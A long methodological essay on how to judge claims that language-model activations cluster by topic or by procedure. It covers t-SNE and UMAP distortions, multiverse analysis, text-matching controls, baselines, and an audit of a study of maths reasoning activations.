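Default settings can be far too low for a large dataset. Van der Hoorn and colleagues also plotted 19,029 nerve-fibre paths from brain scans, which belong to eight known bundles. With the defaults, a perplexity of 30 for t-SNE and an n_neighbors of 15 for UMAP, bundles broke into several pieces. By their measure, the neighbour weights fit the bundles best at a perplexity of 606. One bundle stayed in one piece only when perplexity was raised to 1,331, but at that value other bundles began to merge, so no single perplexity suited all eight.

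Their measure uses the known labels, so choosing perplexity with it has the same problem as choosing a layer for its agreement with the labels.

### The starting layout

Neither method is sure to find the best arrangement, so the result depends on where the points start. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) ran both methods on 7,000 points that lay almost exactly on a circle. From a random start, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. When the points started from their positions on the first two principal components, t-SNE produced a circle. UMAP also did much better when it started from Laplacian eigenmaps, a rough layout computed directly from the links between neighbours.

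UMAP has a reputation for showing the overall arrangement of groups better than t-SNE, and *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, a review of methods for brain recordings, repeats it. Kobak and Linderman traced an influential comparison behind this reputation to the starting layouts. The comparison had started t-SNE at random and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps. They reran it on the same three sets of cell data with both kinds of start:

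| Method and start | Correlation with original distances | Agreement between plots of a sample and of all the data |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
| UMAP, random | 0.14 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.28 to 0.66 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.98 |

The points' starting positions made far more difference than the method. The very high agreement in the last column needs some caution, because a sample and the full dataset have nearly the same principal components. The points therefore start in nearly the same places, so we should expect similar plots whether or not they are accurate. The first column is better evidence of accuracy, and its values never exceed 0.70.

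Results can also differ between runs with identical settings. In one of van der Hoorn and colleagues' UMAP plots of the nerve fibres, one bundle appeared in two parts with another bundle between them, but in a second run it appeared in one piece. The neighbour weights linked nearly all of the split bundle's points, so the split was an artefact of the layout.

Stopping t-SNE too early also causes problems. When Wattenberg and colleagues stopped it after 10 to 120 steps, the plots showed groups squeezed into lines or single dots. These shapes disappeared once the layout had settled.

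### Size, gaps and empty space

Because t-SNE fits a separate bell curve to each point, it largely removes differences in spread. If all the distances in one group are ten times as large as in another, its bell curves are ten times as wide and the weights come out the same. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted two such groups, the groups looked about equally large. In another test, two groups had the same centre, but one was 50 times as spread out. At a perplexity of 50, t-SNE drew the wider group as a ring around the other. A bigger blob for geometry problems than for money problems on a t-SNE plot therefore doesn't show that the geometry activations vary more.

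Gaps between blobs are just as hard to interpret. Two points that are 10 bell-curve widths apart have a relative weight of e^−50, and two points 20 widths apart have e^−200. Both are effectively zero, so beyond a certain distance the weights contain almost no information about how far apart two groups are. Wattenberg and colleagues tried three groups of 50 points, with one pair of groups five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities, the groups looked equally spaced. A perplexity of 50 showed the arrangement well, but when each group had 200 points, no perplexity they tried showed it well.

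The amount of empty space depends largely on how strongly the method pulls neighbours together. Kobak and Linderman note that UMAP draws denser clusters with more white space between them than t-SNE does, but that t-SNE produces very similar plots if some exaggeration stays on. They leave open which version is more faithful to the data. A wide gap between two blobs may therefore reflect the choice of software. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* reports that both methods are known to overstate differences between clusters, hide differences in density and show false paths between groups.

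### The same plot from much weaker clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a t-SNE plot can't show how strongly the data are clustered. The proof depends on a simple property of the neighbour weights. Suppose we add the same constant *C* to every squared distance. Each term in the formula for the weights becomes

exp(−(*d*² + *C*) / 2σ²) = exp(−*d*² / 2σ²) × exp(−*C* / 2σ²)

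The second factor is the same for every neighbour of a given point. It appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The weights and their entropy are therefore unchanged for any σ, so the software chooses the same σ as before. It then draws the same plot if it starts from the same layout.

For example, suppose a set of problems forms two groups, with a squared distance of 1 between problems in the same group and 4 between problems in different groups. The distances are 1 and 2, so the silhouette score is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20, and the silhouette score falls to 0.15/10.20, or about 0.015. The groups are now barely separated by this measure, but the t-SNE plot is identical.

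Real data can differ in this way. We could turn the first dataset into the second by giving each problem its own extra coordinate, set to √50 for that problem and 0 for all the others. Any two problems would then differ by √50 in two of the extra coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. A large component unique to each text would therefore not change the t-SNE plot.

Bergam and colleagues show that for any dataset, whatever its silhouette score, there is another with a score as close to zero as we like and the same set of possible t-SNE plots. They built such a counterpart for a well-known set of 2,638 blood cells, and the two plots were hard to tell apart. Many researchers compress their vectors with PCA before running t-SNE, and the plots are then no longer identical. But in tests with two groups in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different silhouette scores still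 gave similar plots after PCA.

Whether this is a false positive depends on the claim. In the example, every problem is closer to all of its own group than to any member of the other, so the two groups are real. Independent noise in thousands of coordinates also adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Because t-SNE is unaffected by that amount, it can find groups that the noise would otherwise obscure. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. When they tested t-SNE on two bell-shaped groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more uniform as the number of dimensions rose, but the plot hardly changed.

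A t-SNE or UMAP plot doesn't reliably show how strongly activations cluster. Plots of layers 4 and 30 could each show two equally clean blobs, even if the silhouette score is 0.5 at one layer and 0.015 at the other. K-means may also find different groups from those in the plot, because it uses distances in the full activation space.

### Different plots from almost the same data

t-SNE also ignores the overall scale of the data, because the bell curves widen or narrow to match. Together with the result about constants, this has a strange consequence. Take any dataset, shrink it until every squared distance is below 0.01, and add 1 to each. All the points are now almost equally far apart, with squared distances between 1 and 1.01, but t-SNE can still produce every plot that it could produce from the original. We could do the same with a completely different dataset of the same size. The two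 results would differ by at most about 1% in any squared distance and could still give entirely different plots.

Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 points, where changes of no more than 1% produced very different pictures. They designed the changes to have this effect, and random changes of the same size would be unlikely to produce a chosen picture. But vectors with thousands of coordinates are often almost equally far apart, so small differences in how a researcher prepares them could matter more than expected.

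Adding a single point can hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups clearly. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the groups disappeared from the t-SNE plot, though a PCA plot still showed them. Like the very short token embeddings in GPT-2, the new point is closer to almost all the others than they are to each other, so it takes up much of the weight that t-SNE assigns to their neighbors. A researcher who includes the average of all the texts as a landmark could cause the same problem by accident.

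t-SNE can also hide outliers. A point's weights add up to 1 however far it is from the others, so t-SNE has to place it fairly close to some of them. Bergam and colleagues proved that, in a large dataset, the gap on the plot between an outlier and the other points can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the area those points cover. In their experiments, the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. If a massive activation gives a text an enormous vector, the text would probably stand out on a PCA plot but might go unnoticed at the edge of a t-SNE cluster.

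They repeated both tests on vectors from RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points designed to connect the groups could halve the silhouette score, which measures how well the plot separates the topics. Adding 1,100 outliers did not weaken the visible clusters.

UMAP had most of the same weaknesses. Its plot of the blood cells looked broadly the same when Bergam and colleagues replaced the data with the weakly clustered counterpart, although the clusters moved. UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour before it calculates weights, so adding a constant to all the distances doesn't change the weights. This isn't quite the same as adding a constant to the squared distances. UMAP was also extremely unstable when all the points were almost equally far apart. A single added point affected it less than t-SNE, but several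 could still change the clusters considerably. Neither method kept outliers separate from the rest of the data. UMAP tended to place them inside clusters, while t-SNE more often left them at the edges.

### Are the plots still useful?

Bergam and colleagues cite proofs from 2018 and 2019 that t-SNE separates clusters that are round and far enough apart. If the settings are reasonable, a plot with no visible groups is therefore some evidence against such clusters, but weaker evidence against other kinds of groups. Bergam and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of real datasets that had clear classes but didn't meet the conditions of the proofs. t-SNE failed to show those classes even after tuning.

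The order of neighbours is also informative. Adding a constant to every squared distance changes how much closer one neighbour is than another, but not which one is closer. The plots can therefore contain real information about neighbours even if their distances are unreliable. Researchers in biology, who use t-SNE and UMAP to plot cells by their gene activity, disagree about how much of this information the plots preserve.

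Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the plot with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original data. The average overlap was typically fewer than 14 cells. They also ranked cell types by their distance from each other, and the rankings from the plot had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those from the original data. In one comparison, two methods for merging datasets mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but UMAP made one look well mixed and the other unmixed. They also built a program that forces data into the shape of an elephant, and the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP by their measures of distance.

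Some loss is unavoidable in any flat plot. Suppose one text is a neighbour of many others that are not neighbours of each other. A faithful plot would put all of them within some distance *r* of the central text but more than *r* from one another, and a page has room for only five. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that for almost all possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions a faithful plot needs grows with the logarithm of the number of points. The same is true for most patterns with clear clusters. But the theorem only covers plots that get every neighbour right, so it doesn't show how many a good plot gets wrong. A plot could misplace many neighbours within each cluster and still show the clusters correctly.

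That is roughly how Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, defend the plots. They confirmed the elephant result but objected that it tested only distances. They then checked whether a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the plot belonged to the same cell type:

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA plot and elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cell type predicted correctly from neighbours | over 90% | under 62% |
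| Original neighbours still among the nearest | 15% to 40% | under 5% |

So most of a cell's neighbours on the plot are not its original nearest neighbours, but they are usually cells of the same type. The cell-type labels came from earlier cluster analyses, which might have favoured these methods, but simulated data with known types showed the same pattern.

Lause and colleagues also found that the cell types had much higher silhouette scores on the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original space. They suggest that distances in so many dimensions are a poor guide, which may be right. But the result on added constants shows that t-SNE can raise the silhouette score however weak the original clusters are, so the accuracy of the neighbours is a better argument for the plots than the silhouette scores.

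Both sides agree that these plots distort distances and that nobody should use them for measurement. Chari and Pachter consider them counterproductive even for exploring data, while Lause and colleagues recommend them for suggesting hypotheses that researchers then test in the original space. The second position seems reasonable for activations. If known topics occupy separate regions of a t-SNE plot, texts with neighbouring activations probably tend to share a topic. We learn much less from seven blobs in an unlabelled plot, because the number of blobs could change with the perplexity.

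### Varying n_neighbors

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use such plots more carefully. It studies a small model with two layers and 16 attention heads, and describes each of 260,000 tokens by 16 *susceptibilities*, one per head. Unlike an activation, a susceptibility measures how the model's error on one token varies with its overall error when a head's weights change slightly.

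In the UMAP plot, these vectors formed a long, thin shape with different kinds of token in different regions. One part, which they called the "spacing fin", contained spaces that followed other spaces. To find out which features were real, they redrew the plot with n_neighbors from 15 up to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any feature that didn't appear in every version. For the highest values, they kept one token in eight and set n_neighbors to 1,000, which is the same share of the data (3%) as 8,000 neighbours in the full set. Varying min_dist from 0 to 0.5 made no substantial difference.

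They also had evidence from outside the plots. The average susceptibilities of spaces changed with the number of spaces before them, and the fin appeared in all four models they trained. The fin wasn't visible in PCA even with three components, although the first two explained 98% of the variance.

At one stage of training, the fin separated from the main shape, then later rejoined it. Wang and colleagues report that the separation remained when they raised n_neighbors from 45 to 125, but only two of the four models showed it. The fin itself is therefore a much more reliable finding than its temporary separation.

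The same procedure would work for activations, although these results are not evidence about how activations cluster. It can detect features that depend on the number of neighbours, but not distortions that every UMAP plot has, such as equalised density. The size of a blob is therefore uninformative even if it looks the same at every setting.

### A plot of sixteen documents

Some studies use t-SNE on very few points. *Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, April 2026) tested whether a document that defines an AI agent's identity has a characteristic place in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. There were 16 documents: the original, seven paraphrases, seven documents for other agents such as a fitness coach and a financial analyst, and a five-sentence summary of the original. Vasilenko averaged each document's activations over all its tokens and ran t-SNE with a perplexity of 5. At all three layers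 tested, the original and its paraphrases formed one cluster, the documents for other agents formed another, and the summary fell outside both.

Vasilenko defends the perplexity of 5 as within the recommended range of 5 to 50, but with 16 points, it gives each point the equivalent of five neighbours, a third of all the others. This suits the paraphrases, since each has seven close relatives. The other agents have little in common by design, but t-SNE still gives each of them the equivalent of five neighbours, so it may group them only because they are all unlike the original. Moving one or two points could noticeably change the picture.

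At layer 8, the original and its paraphrases have an average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) of 0.011 from one another and 0.026 from the other agents. The summary is 0.248 from the centre of the paraphrases, nearly ten times as far as the other agents. A t-SNE plot can't be relied on to show a difference of that size. Part of the distance may come from length, since the summary has only 88 words and the average over tokens includes the first one.

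In an appendix, Vasilenko writes that the plot is for visualisation only and isn't statistical evidence. Vasilenko bases the study's claims on the cosine distances, which separate the two groups almost completely. The meaning of this separation is less clear, because the other agents differ from the original in subject matter as well as in how they are supposed to think, and paraphrases of the financial analyst's document also formed a tight cluster. Vasilenko accepts that such clustering is a general property of language models.

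Sixteen documents have only 120 pairwise distances, so there is little need for t-SNE. Vasilenko plots all of them for layer 16 as a grid of colours, which shows a clear block of low distances among the paraphrases and how far away the summary is.

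## Testing whether a grouping survives other choices

If a paper reports only one combination of readout, layer, distance and number of clusters, readers can't tell whether another would have given a different grouping.

Steegen et al. (2016) addressed the same problem in psychology. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, they proposed a *multiverse analysis*, which means running every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results. They reanalysed a published finding that women's religiosity varied with their fertility, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original study reported a p-value of 0.012. Steegen et al. listed other reasonable ways to define fertile days, classify relationships and exclude participants, which gave 120 internally consistent combinations. Only seven of these produced a p-value below 0.05.

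Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) described a similar method in *Specification Curve*. They plot the results from lowest to highest and mark the choices behind each result below it, so readers can see which choices matter.

Nobody seems to have published a full multiverse analysis of clusters in activations. The closest example, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), studies *circuits*, small sets of a model's connections that supposedly produce a particular behaviour. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings from published software to find the circuit that GPT-2 uses to identify who receives something in a sentence. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The circuit was mainly in the early layers in 48% of those cases and mainly in the late layers in 44%, so two competent researchers could easily have published contradictory explanations. The study covers only one small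 model and one task.

Experiments on what models write can be just as fragile. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. The results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people typically show.

### Setting up 120 analyses

Suppose a researcher has 160 maths problems covering four topics and four procedures, with ten problems for each combination. The model has 32 layers.

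| Step | Options |
|---|---|
| Readout | Average of all the problem's tokens; average of its last five tokens; last token |
| Layer | 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 |
| Distance | Euclidean; cosine |
| Number of clusters (*k*) | 2, 4, 8, 16 |

This gives 3 × 5 × 2 × 4 = 120 analyses. The model only has to process each problem once, and running k-means 120 times on 160 vectors is quick.

The list should include only defensible options. In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) suggest asking whether a researcher could justify an analysis to a reviewer if it were the only one in the paper. They apply this test to whole combinations, because two reasonable options may not work together. In a model with massive activations, an average that includes the first token fails the test because it is known to distort distances. The list should also exclude near-duplicates. Loyola and colleagues found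 that mean pooling and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each coordinate, gave broadly similar results for colour descriptions, so including both would mostly count the same result twice.

The researcher should fix the list before looking at any clusters, then calculate the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between every clustering and the topic labels, and between every clustering and the procedure labels. These scores depend partly on *k*. If four clusters match the four topics exactly, the ARI is 1. It is 0.59 if each topic splits evenly into two clusters, and 0.31 if each splits evenly into four. If there are two clusters, each containing two topics, it is 0.5. A fall in ARI from *k* = 4 to *k* = 16 therefore doesn't necessarily mean the grouping is less accurate, and comparisons between topic and procedure should use the same *k*.

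Mixing circuits of different sizes can reverse a conclusion about their stability. In Mahale's study, two randomly chosen analyses disagreed 73% of the time for real circuits and 68% for random ones, so the real circuits seemed less stable. But among circuits of equal size, the figures were 27% and 42%, so the real circuits seemed more stable.

### Reading the results

This table shows invented results for the same 160 problems in three models. With shuffled labels, the null baseline, the median ARI in each row exceeds 0.01 only 5% of the time.

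| Model | Readout (40 analyses each) | Median ARI with topic | Median ARI with procedure | Analyses in which topic scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All tokens | 0.41 | 0.00 | 40 |
| A | Last five tokens | 0.36 | 0.02 | 40 |
| A | Last token | 0.29 | 0.04 | 38 |
| B | All tokens | 0.38 | 0.01 | 40 |
| B | Last five tokens | 0.14 | 0.19 | 15 |
| B | Last token | 0.03 | 0.33 | 1 |
| C | All tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 21 |
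| C | Last five tokens | 0.00 | −0.01 | 23 |
| C | Last token | −0.01 | 0.00 | 18 |

In model A, the activations group more by topic than by procedure in 118 of the 120 analyses. The clusters still match procedure slightly at the last token, where the ARI of 0.04 is above the baseline.

In model B, activations group by topic when averaged over the whole problem and by procedure when taken from the last token. Topic is the stronger grouping in 56 of the 120 analyses, a count that on its own would suggest a draw. Reporting only the best result for procedure, or only the overall median, would hide this difference between readouts.

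In model C, neither grouping beats the baseline. K-means still returned clusters in all 120 analyses, but they match neither set of labels. They may follow another property, such as the size of the answer, or arbitrarily divide a single cloud of points.

A full report would also break the results down by layer, distance and *k*. In model A, for example, the two analyses in which topic didn't rank first might both come from layer 24, and the medians for each readout wouldn't show that.

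### Why the results are not independent

All 120 analyses use the same problems and the same activations, so their results are not independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, and the clusters at *k* = 8 may largely be subdivisions of those at *k* = 4. If ten of the geometry problems happen to share an unusual phrase, that phrase can affect every analysis. If the analyses were independent and topic and procedure were equally likely to win each one, topic would win 90 or more out of 120 less than once in ten million tries, but that probability does not apply here.

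A simple count of how many analyses agree can be misleading. Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, and 1,704 of their 1,728 analyses pointed in the predicted direction. They then shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and repeated all the analyses each time. About 16% of the shuffled datasets gave results at least as one-sided, even though shuffling had removed any link between names and deaths.

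The same test works for clusters. The researcher chooses one summary, such as the median ARI with topic across all 120 analyses, and compares it with the same summary for shuffled labels. K-means doesn't use the labels, so the clusters stay the same and only the ARIs need recalculating. If several problems share a template, their labels must move together, or the test will treat them as independent evidence. The test shows whether the clusters match topic better than chance, but not whether they reliably match topic better than procedure. Repeating the analyses on new sets of problems is a better check of that.

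The number of wins also depends on how the researcher built the list. If we replaced model B's last-five-token readout with another average over the whole problem, topic would probably win about 80 analyses instead of 56, even though the model would be the same.

### Groupings that appear under only some choices

A grouping can be real even if most of the 120 analyses miss it. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that the unsuitable analyses in a multiverse can hide a true effect. Suppose there are five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time. Only one of the 32 combinations (3%) uses all five better options. With three options per decision, it is one in 243 (0.4%). We would learn little about the effect from the median of all the results.

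Different readouts aren't equivalent tests of a grouping. Averaging over all the tokens dilutes a procedure signal at the last few, so failing to find a grouping in the average isn't evidence against one at the end of the prompt. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that its measure of cluster structure was zero for sentence averages in every layer of BLOOM, OPT and XGLM, although individual tokens in the same models did show clusters. In Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the measure peaked at 0.41 to 0.56 for sentence averages and at about 0.85 to 0.91 for tokens.

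Researchers could also use this argument to excuse almost any lucky result, so they should say in advance where the grouping ought to appear and why. For example, "Procedure will group at the last token in the later layers" is a prediction that could prove false. Eight successes are also much more convincing if they come from the last token in four neighbouring layers, with both distances, than if they come from scattered combinations. If there is no good reason to prefer the successful settings, Steegen et al. recommend reserving judgement.

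Committing to one analysis in advance prevents the researcher from picking a favourable one later, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold under other analyses. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest committing to the whole set of analyses instead.

### Matching the texts

Even if all 120 analyses agree, we can still be wrong about what the clusters represent, because a flaw in the texts affects them all. The next controls therefore change the texts or the model.

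Matching texts for length rules out the explanation that clusters separate short texts from long ones. For every 30-token listing problem, for example, the collection should contain an equation problem of about 30 tokens. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) points out that earlier studies compared averaged activations across natural or programming languages without this control. Some of these studies concluded that multilingual models represent other languages in a form close to English.

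Sentence length can account for nearly all of an apparent result. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) looked for directions in activations that represent a concept. In one model's averages for Yoruba text, the best layer had an agreement score of 0.943, but its overlap with sentence length was 0.997. No layer in the main analysis stayed within the study's limit on that overlap.

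Matching the wording across procedures rules out clusters based on shared phrases. If every listing problem begins "In how many ways" and no equation problem does, k-means may group the problems by their opening words. Perfect matching is rarely possible because some words are part of the procedure, but each procedure can be phrased in several ways, and different procedures can share some of those phrasings.

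The prompt format should be identical throughout, including the instructions, any solved examples, the final punctuation and the chat template. Otherwise the clusters may reflect differences in format, especially when the activations are read from the last token.

Each topic and procedure should also come from the same mix of sources. If all the geometry problems come from competitions and all the money problems from school textbooks, a grouping by source will look like a grouping by topic. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) shows how mixing sources, in this case languages, can create one relationship and hide another. With all languages combined, one activation statistic had a correlation of 0.30 with the outcome of interest, but controlling for language reduced it to 0.06. Another statistic's correlation went from −0.01 to −0.13, so a researcher who looked only at the combined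 data would have kept the wrong statistic.

Comparisons between collections also need equal sample sizes. Loyola and colleagues cut their larger datasets down to the size of the smallest and repeated this with different random samples. This ensures that no collection scores differently just because it contains more texts.

### Crossing topic with procedure

In a crossed design, each procedure appears equally often in every topic, so clusters cannot match the procedure labels only because procedure and topic are correlated.

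Suppose 80% of the money problems require listing cases and 80% of the geometry problems require an equation. If there are equal numbers of each topic, clusters that match topic perfectly have an ARI of 0.36 with procedure. A researcher with only the procedure labels might report a moderate grouping by procedure, although the clusters contain no information about procedure beyond its link with topic. In a crossed collection, the same clusters would have an ARI of about zero with procedure.

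In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) built two sets of problems, each pairing each of two topics with each of two solution methods. The first set covers probability and combinatorics, and its methods are invariants (finding a quantity that stays the same) and double counting (counting the same thing in two ways). It has 500 problems for each of the four combinations. The second covers number theory and geometry with two other methods, and has 200 problems per combination.

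gpt-oss-120b wrote the problems and then solved each one eight more times with no method suggested. Three other language models labelled the methods in these solutions, and a problem stayed in the set only if all three agreed on its label. This check matters because a problem written for one method may be easier to solve by another.

The study trained models on one combination of method and topic and tested them on another, so it doesn't show how activations cluster, though its design would suit a cluster analysis. Training on the same method in a different topic gave better results than training on the same topic with a different method, by 10.8 percentage points in the first set and 14.3 in the second.

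Crossing doesn't remove differences in wording. In the second set, the average similarity between a problem and its nearest neighbour was 0.73 when the two shared a topic and 0.54 when they shared a method, as measured by a separate embedding model. Activations could therefore group by topic in this set simply because problems on the same topic use similar words.

### Plain text and untrained models

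A researcher can test whether wording alone could produce the clusters by running the same analysis on the plain text. One common method represents each text by its word counts, giving less weight to words that appear in many texts. If these vectors produce the same clusters as the activations, the clusters are not evidence that the model has organised the texts in any way beyond their wording, though it may have done so.

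The baseline must use the same text as the readout. If the researcher averages activations over the model's written solutions, the baseline needs those solutions too, since phrases such as "case 1" and "solve for *x*" may reveal the procedure. Clustering by length alone is also a useful baseline. Another simple one uses the model's starting vectors for the tokens, before any layer has changed them. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), a paper on how shared words distort measures of neuron activity, includes such a baseline for eight models.

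*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) argues that language models give less varied responses than people do. It tested this with three embedding models, but because these might share a bias, it also compared the text directly, using sequences of four characters. The two approaches agreed on the direction of the difference in 97.7% of the 299 combinations of model and language. This agreement supports a claim about what the models wrote, but it would weaken a claim that clusters come from a model's internal processing.

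Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model, with random weights, tests whether the architecture and the readout produce the clusters without any learning. The untrained copy's activations still carry information about the text, because each word has its own fixed starting vector. If these vectors are all the same length and nearly at right angles, the averages for two texts of 20 different words each have a cosine of about 0.4 when the texts share eight words, and about 0.1 when they share two. The untrained copy can therefore group texts by vocabulary, and often by topic.

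If the trained model's ARI with topic is 0.40 and the untrained copy's is 0.38, training has added little to the grouping. If the untrained copy's ARI is 0.05, the grouping depends on what the model learned. Several untrained copies with different random weights are better than one. This control can also mislead, because massive activations develop during training and can cause texts to group by length. That grouping could be absent from the untrained copy and look like something the model had learned about the texts.

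### New texts and edited texts

Repeating the analysis on new texts can rule out that the settings just happened to suit the first sample. The researcher keeps the settings fixed, assigns each new text to the nearest existing cluster centre, and calculates the ARI with the new labels. One new sample may not be enough. In the Yoruba example, no layer qualified in the main division of the topics, but at least one did in 14 of the 20 divisions the study tried.

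Testing a grouping on new problems from the same templates only checks whether it depends on which problems happened to be sampled. A claim about topic and procedure in general also requires testing on new topics and new procedures, which is why Goudarzi and colleagues built a second set of problems for their training study.

The remaining control is to edit a text so that only one property changes. It rules out the explanation that clusters follow some unlabelled property that happens to accompany procedure in the collection, such as difficulty. Take the coin problem, "In how many ways can 5-cent and 10-cent coins make 20 cents?" We can edit it in two ways:

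- Change the topic: "In how many ways can 5-cm and 10-cm rods make 20 cm?"
- Change the procedure: "How many 5-cent coins, added to one 10-cent coin, make 20 cents?"

All three versions have 12 words. The rods problem still requires listing three cases, while the last version reduces to the equation 5*x* + 10 = 20. If the clusters reflect how a problem is solved, the rods problem should stay in the same cluster as the original and the equation problem should move.

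The researcher also needs paraphrases that change neither property, because any edit will move some texts near a boundary. If 60% of the problems change cluster after a change of procedure, this is strong evidence when only 10% move after a paraphrase, but very weak evidence when 55% do. The cluster centres must stay fixed, or problems may seem to move when k-means has only redrawn the boundaries.

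Goudarzi and colleagues used a variant of this test in their study of maths activations. They kept the problem the same and asked the model to solve it by different methods, then compared the effect with that of paraphrasing the problem. However, the request names or describes the method, and the written solutions differ in wording as well as procedure, so this test also needs a plain-text baseline.

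### What a paper should report

To judge a claim about clusters, a reader needs at least the following:

- the number of texts, their sources and lengths, the full prompt format, and a table of how many texts have each combination of topic and procedure
- how the researchers assigned the labels and how often independent labellers agreed
- the model, the layers, the exact tokens in the readout and any tokens left out
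- the scaling, compression, distance and clustering algorithm, with the number of clusters and restarts
- every combination of settings tried, including failed ones, and which choices came before anyone saw the clusters
- the distribution of agreement with topic and with procedure, broken down by each choice and shown beside a null baseline
- the same scores for plain text, text length and untrained copies of the model
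- the results on new texts and edited texts
- for any plot, its settings and starting layout, or the variance explained if it uses PCA
- example texts from every cluster, picked at random or by a stated rule

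## A worked audit: do maths activations group by topic or by approach?

In September 2026, Goudarzi and colleagues claimed that language models organise their mathematical reasoning by approach (the paper's word for procedure) rather than by topic. The study is a good test case because it addresses the question directly and describes nearly every step from the problems to the conclusion. Nobody seems to have published a replication or a reply yet.

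### From a solution to a signature

The study used eight open models: three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and two models from Mistral. Each model solved the same 3,800 problems from five published sources, with up to 200 problems for each of 19 topic labels. This gave 30,400 written solutions.

The researchers then ran each solution through the model that had written it and took measurements at the reasoning tokens only, leaving out the problem and the final answer. They didn't average the activation vectors. Instead, they calculated three numbers for each module (a component of the network) that they recorded:

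mean size = average of |value| over all coordinates and reasoning tokens

RMS size = √(average of value² over all coordinates and reasoning tokens)

importance = mean size × gradient size

The gradient measures how much the model's error in predicting its own solution would change if the module's weights changed slightly. The *signature* of a solution is the list of these numbers for all the modules.

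They scaled each signature to length one, compressed it to 20 numbers using a method like PCA but without centring, and scaled it to length one again. They then ran k-means separately for each of the 40 combinations of model and source, choosing the number of clusters between 5 and 12 that gave the highest silhouette score. A cluster counts as topic-pure if more than 70% of its solutions have the same topic label.

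| Source | Problems | Topic labels | Average *k* | Average silhouette | Topic-pure clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Mathematics (generated from templates) | 1,000 | 5 | 6.75 | 0.283 | 28 of 54 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 200 | 1 | 5.38 | 0.166 | 43 of 43 |
| MathQA (word problems) | 400 | 2 | 5.25 | 0.200 | 11 of 42 |
| NuminaMath (competition problems) | 1,000 | 5 | 5.75 | 0.195 | 1 of 46 |
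| MATH (competition problems) | 1,200 | 6 | 5.00 | 0.175 | 0 of 40 |
| All | 3,800 | 19 | 5.62 | 0.204 | 83 of 225 |

Clustering each source separately was a good decision. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when sources are pooled. They took deductive, inductive and abductive problems from three different benchmarks. A probe on Qwen3-14B told the three kinds apart with 100% accuracy, and a UMAP plot showed three clean clusters. But the probe's accuracy fell to chance when they removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response.

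That fall was inevitable because each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the benchmark also removed the average differences between the kinds of reasoning. This design can't detect such differences, so the result isn't evidence that the model lacks them. Clusters found within a single source can't come from differences between benchmarks, though they can still come from differences in length and style.

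### Sizes without directions

None of the three numbers depends on the direction of an activation. The activations (3, 4) and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions, but both have a mean size of 3.5 and an RMS size of 3.54. The model may well represent most of its information about topic by direction, which affects the signature only indirectly. The low agreement with topic could therefore come from the signature rather than the model. The study doesn't include the obvious comparison, ordinary mean pooling over the same tokens.

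Sizes also vary for reasons other than procedure. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) argues that activation vectors get longer when a model is reasoning, so the signature may partly reflect how much reasoning a solution contains. *What Happened in LLMs Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking* (2024) found that gradients were larger and varied more between layers for answers without detailed reasoning than for answers with it. Two solutions that use the same procedure could have different signatures because one is terse and the other spells out every step.

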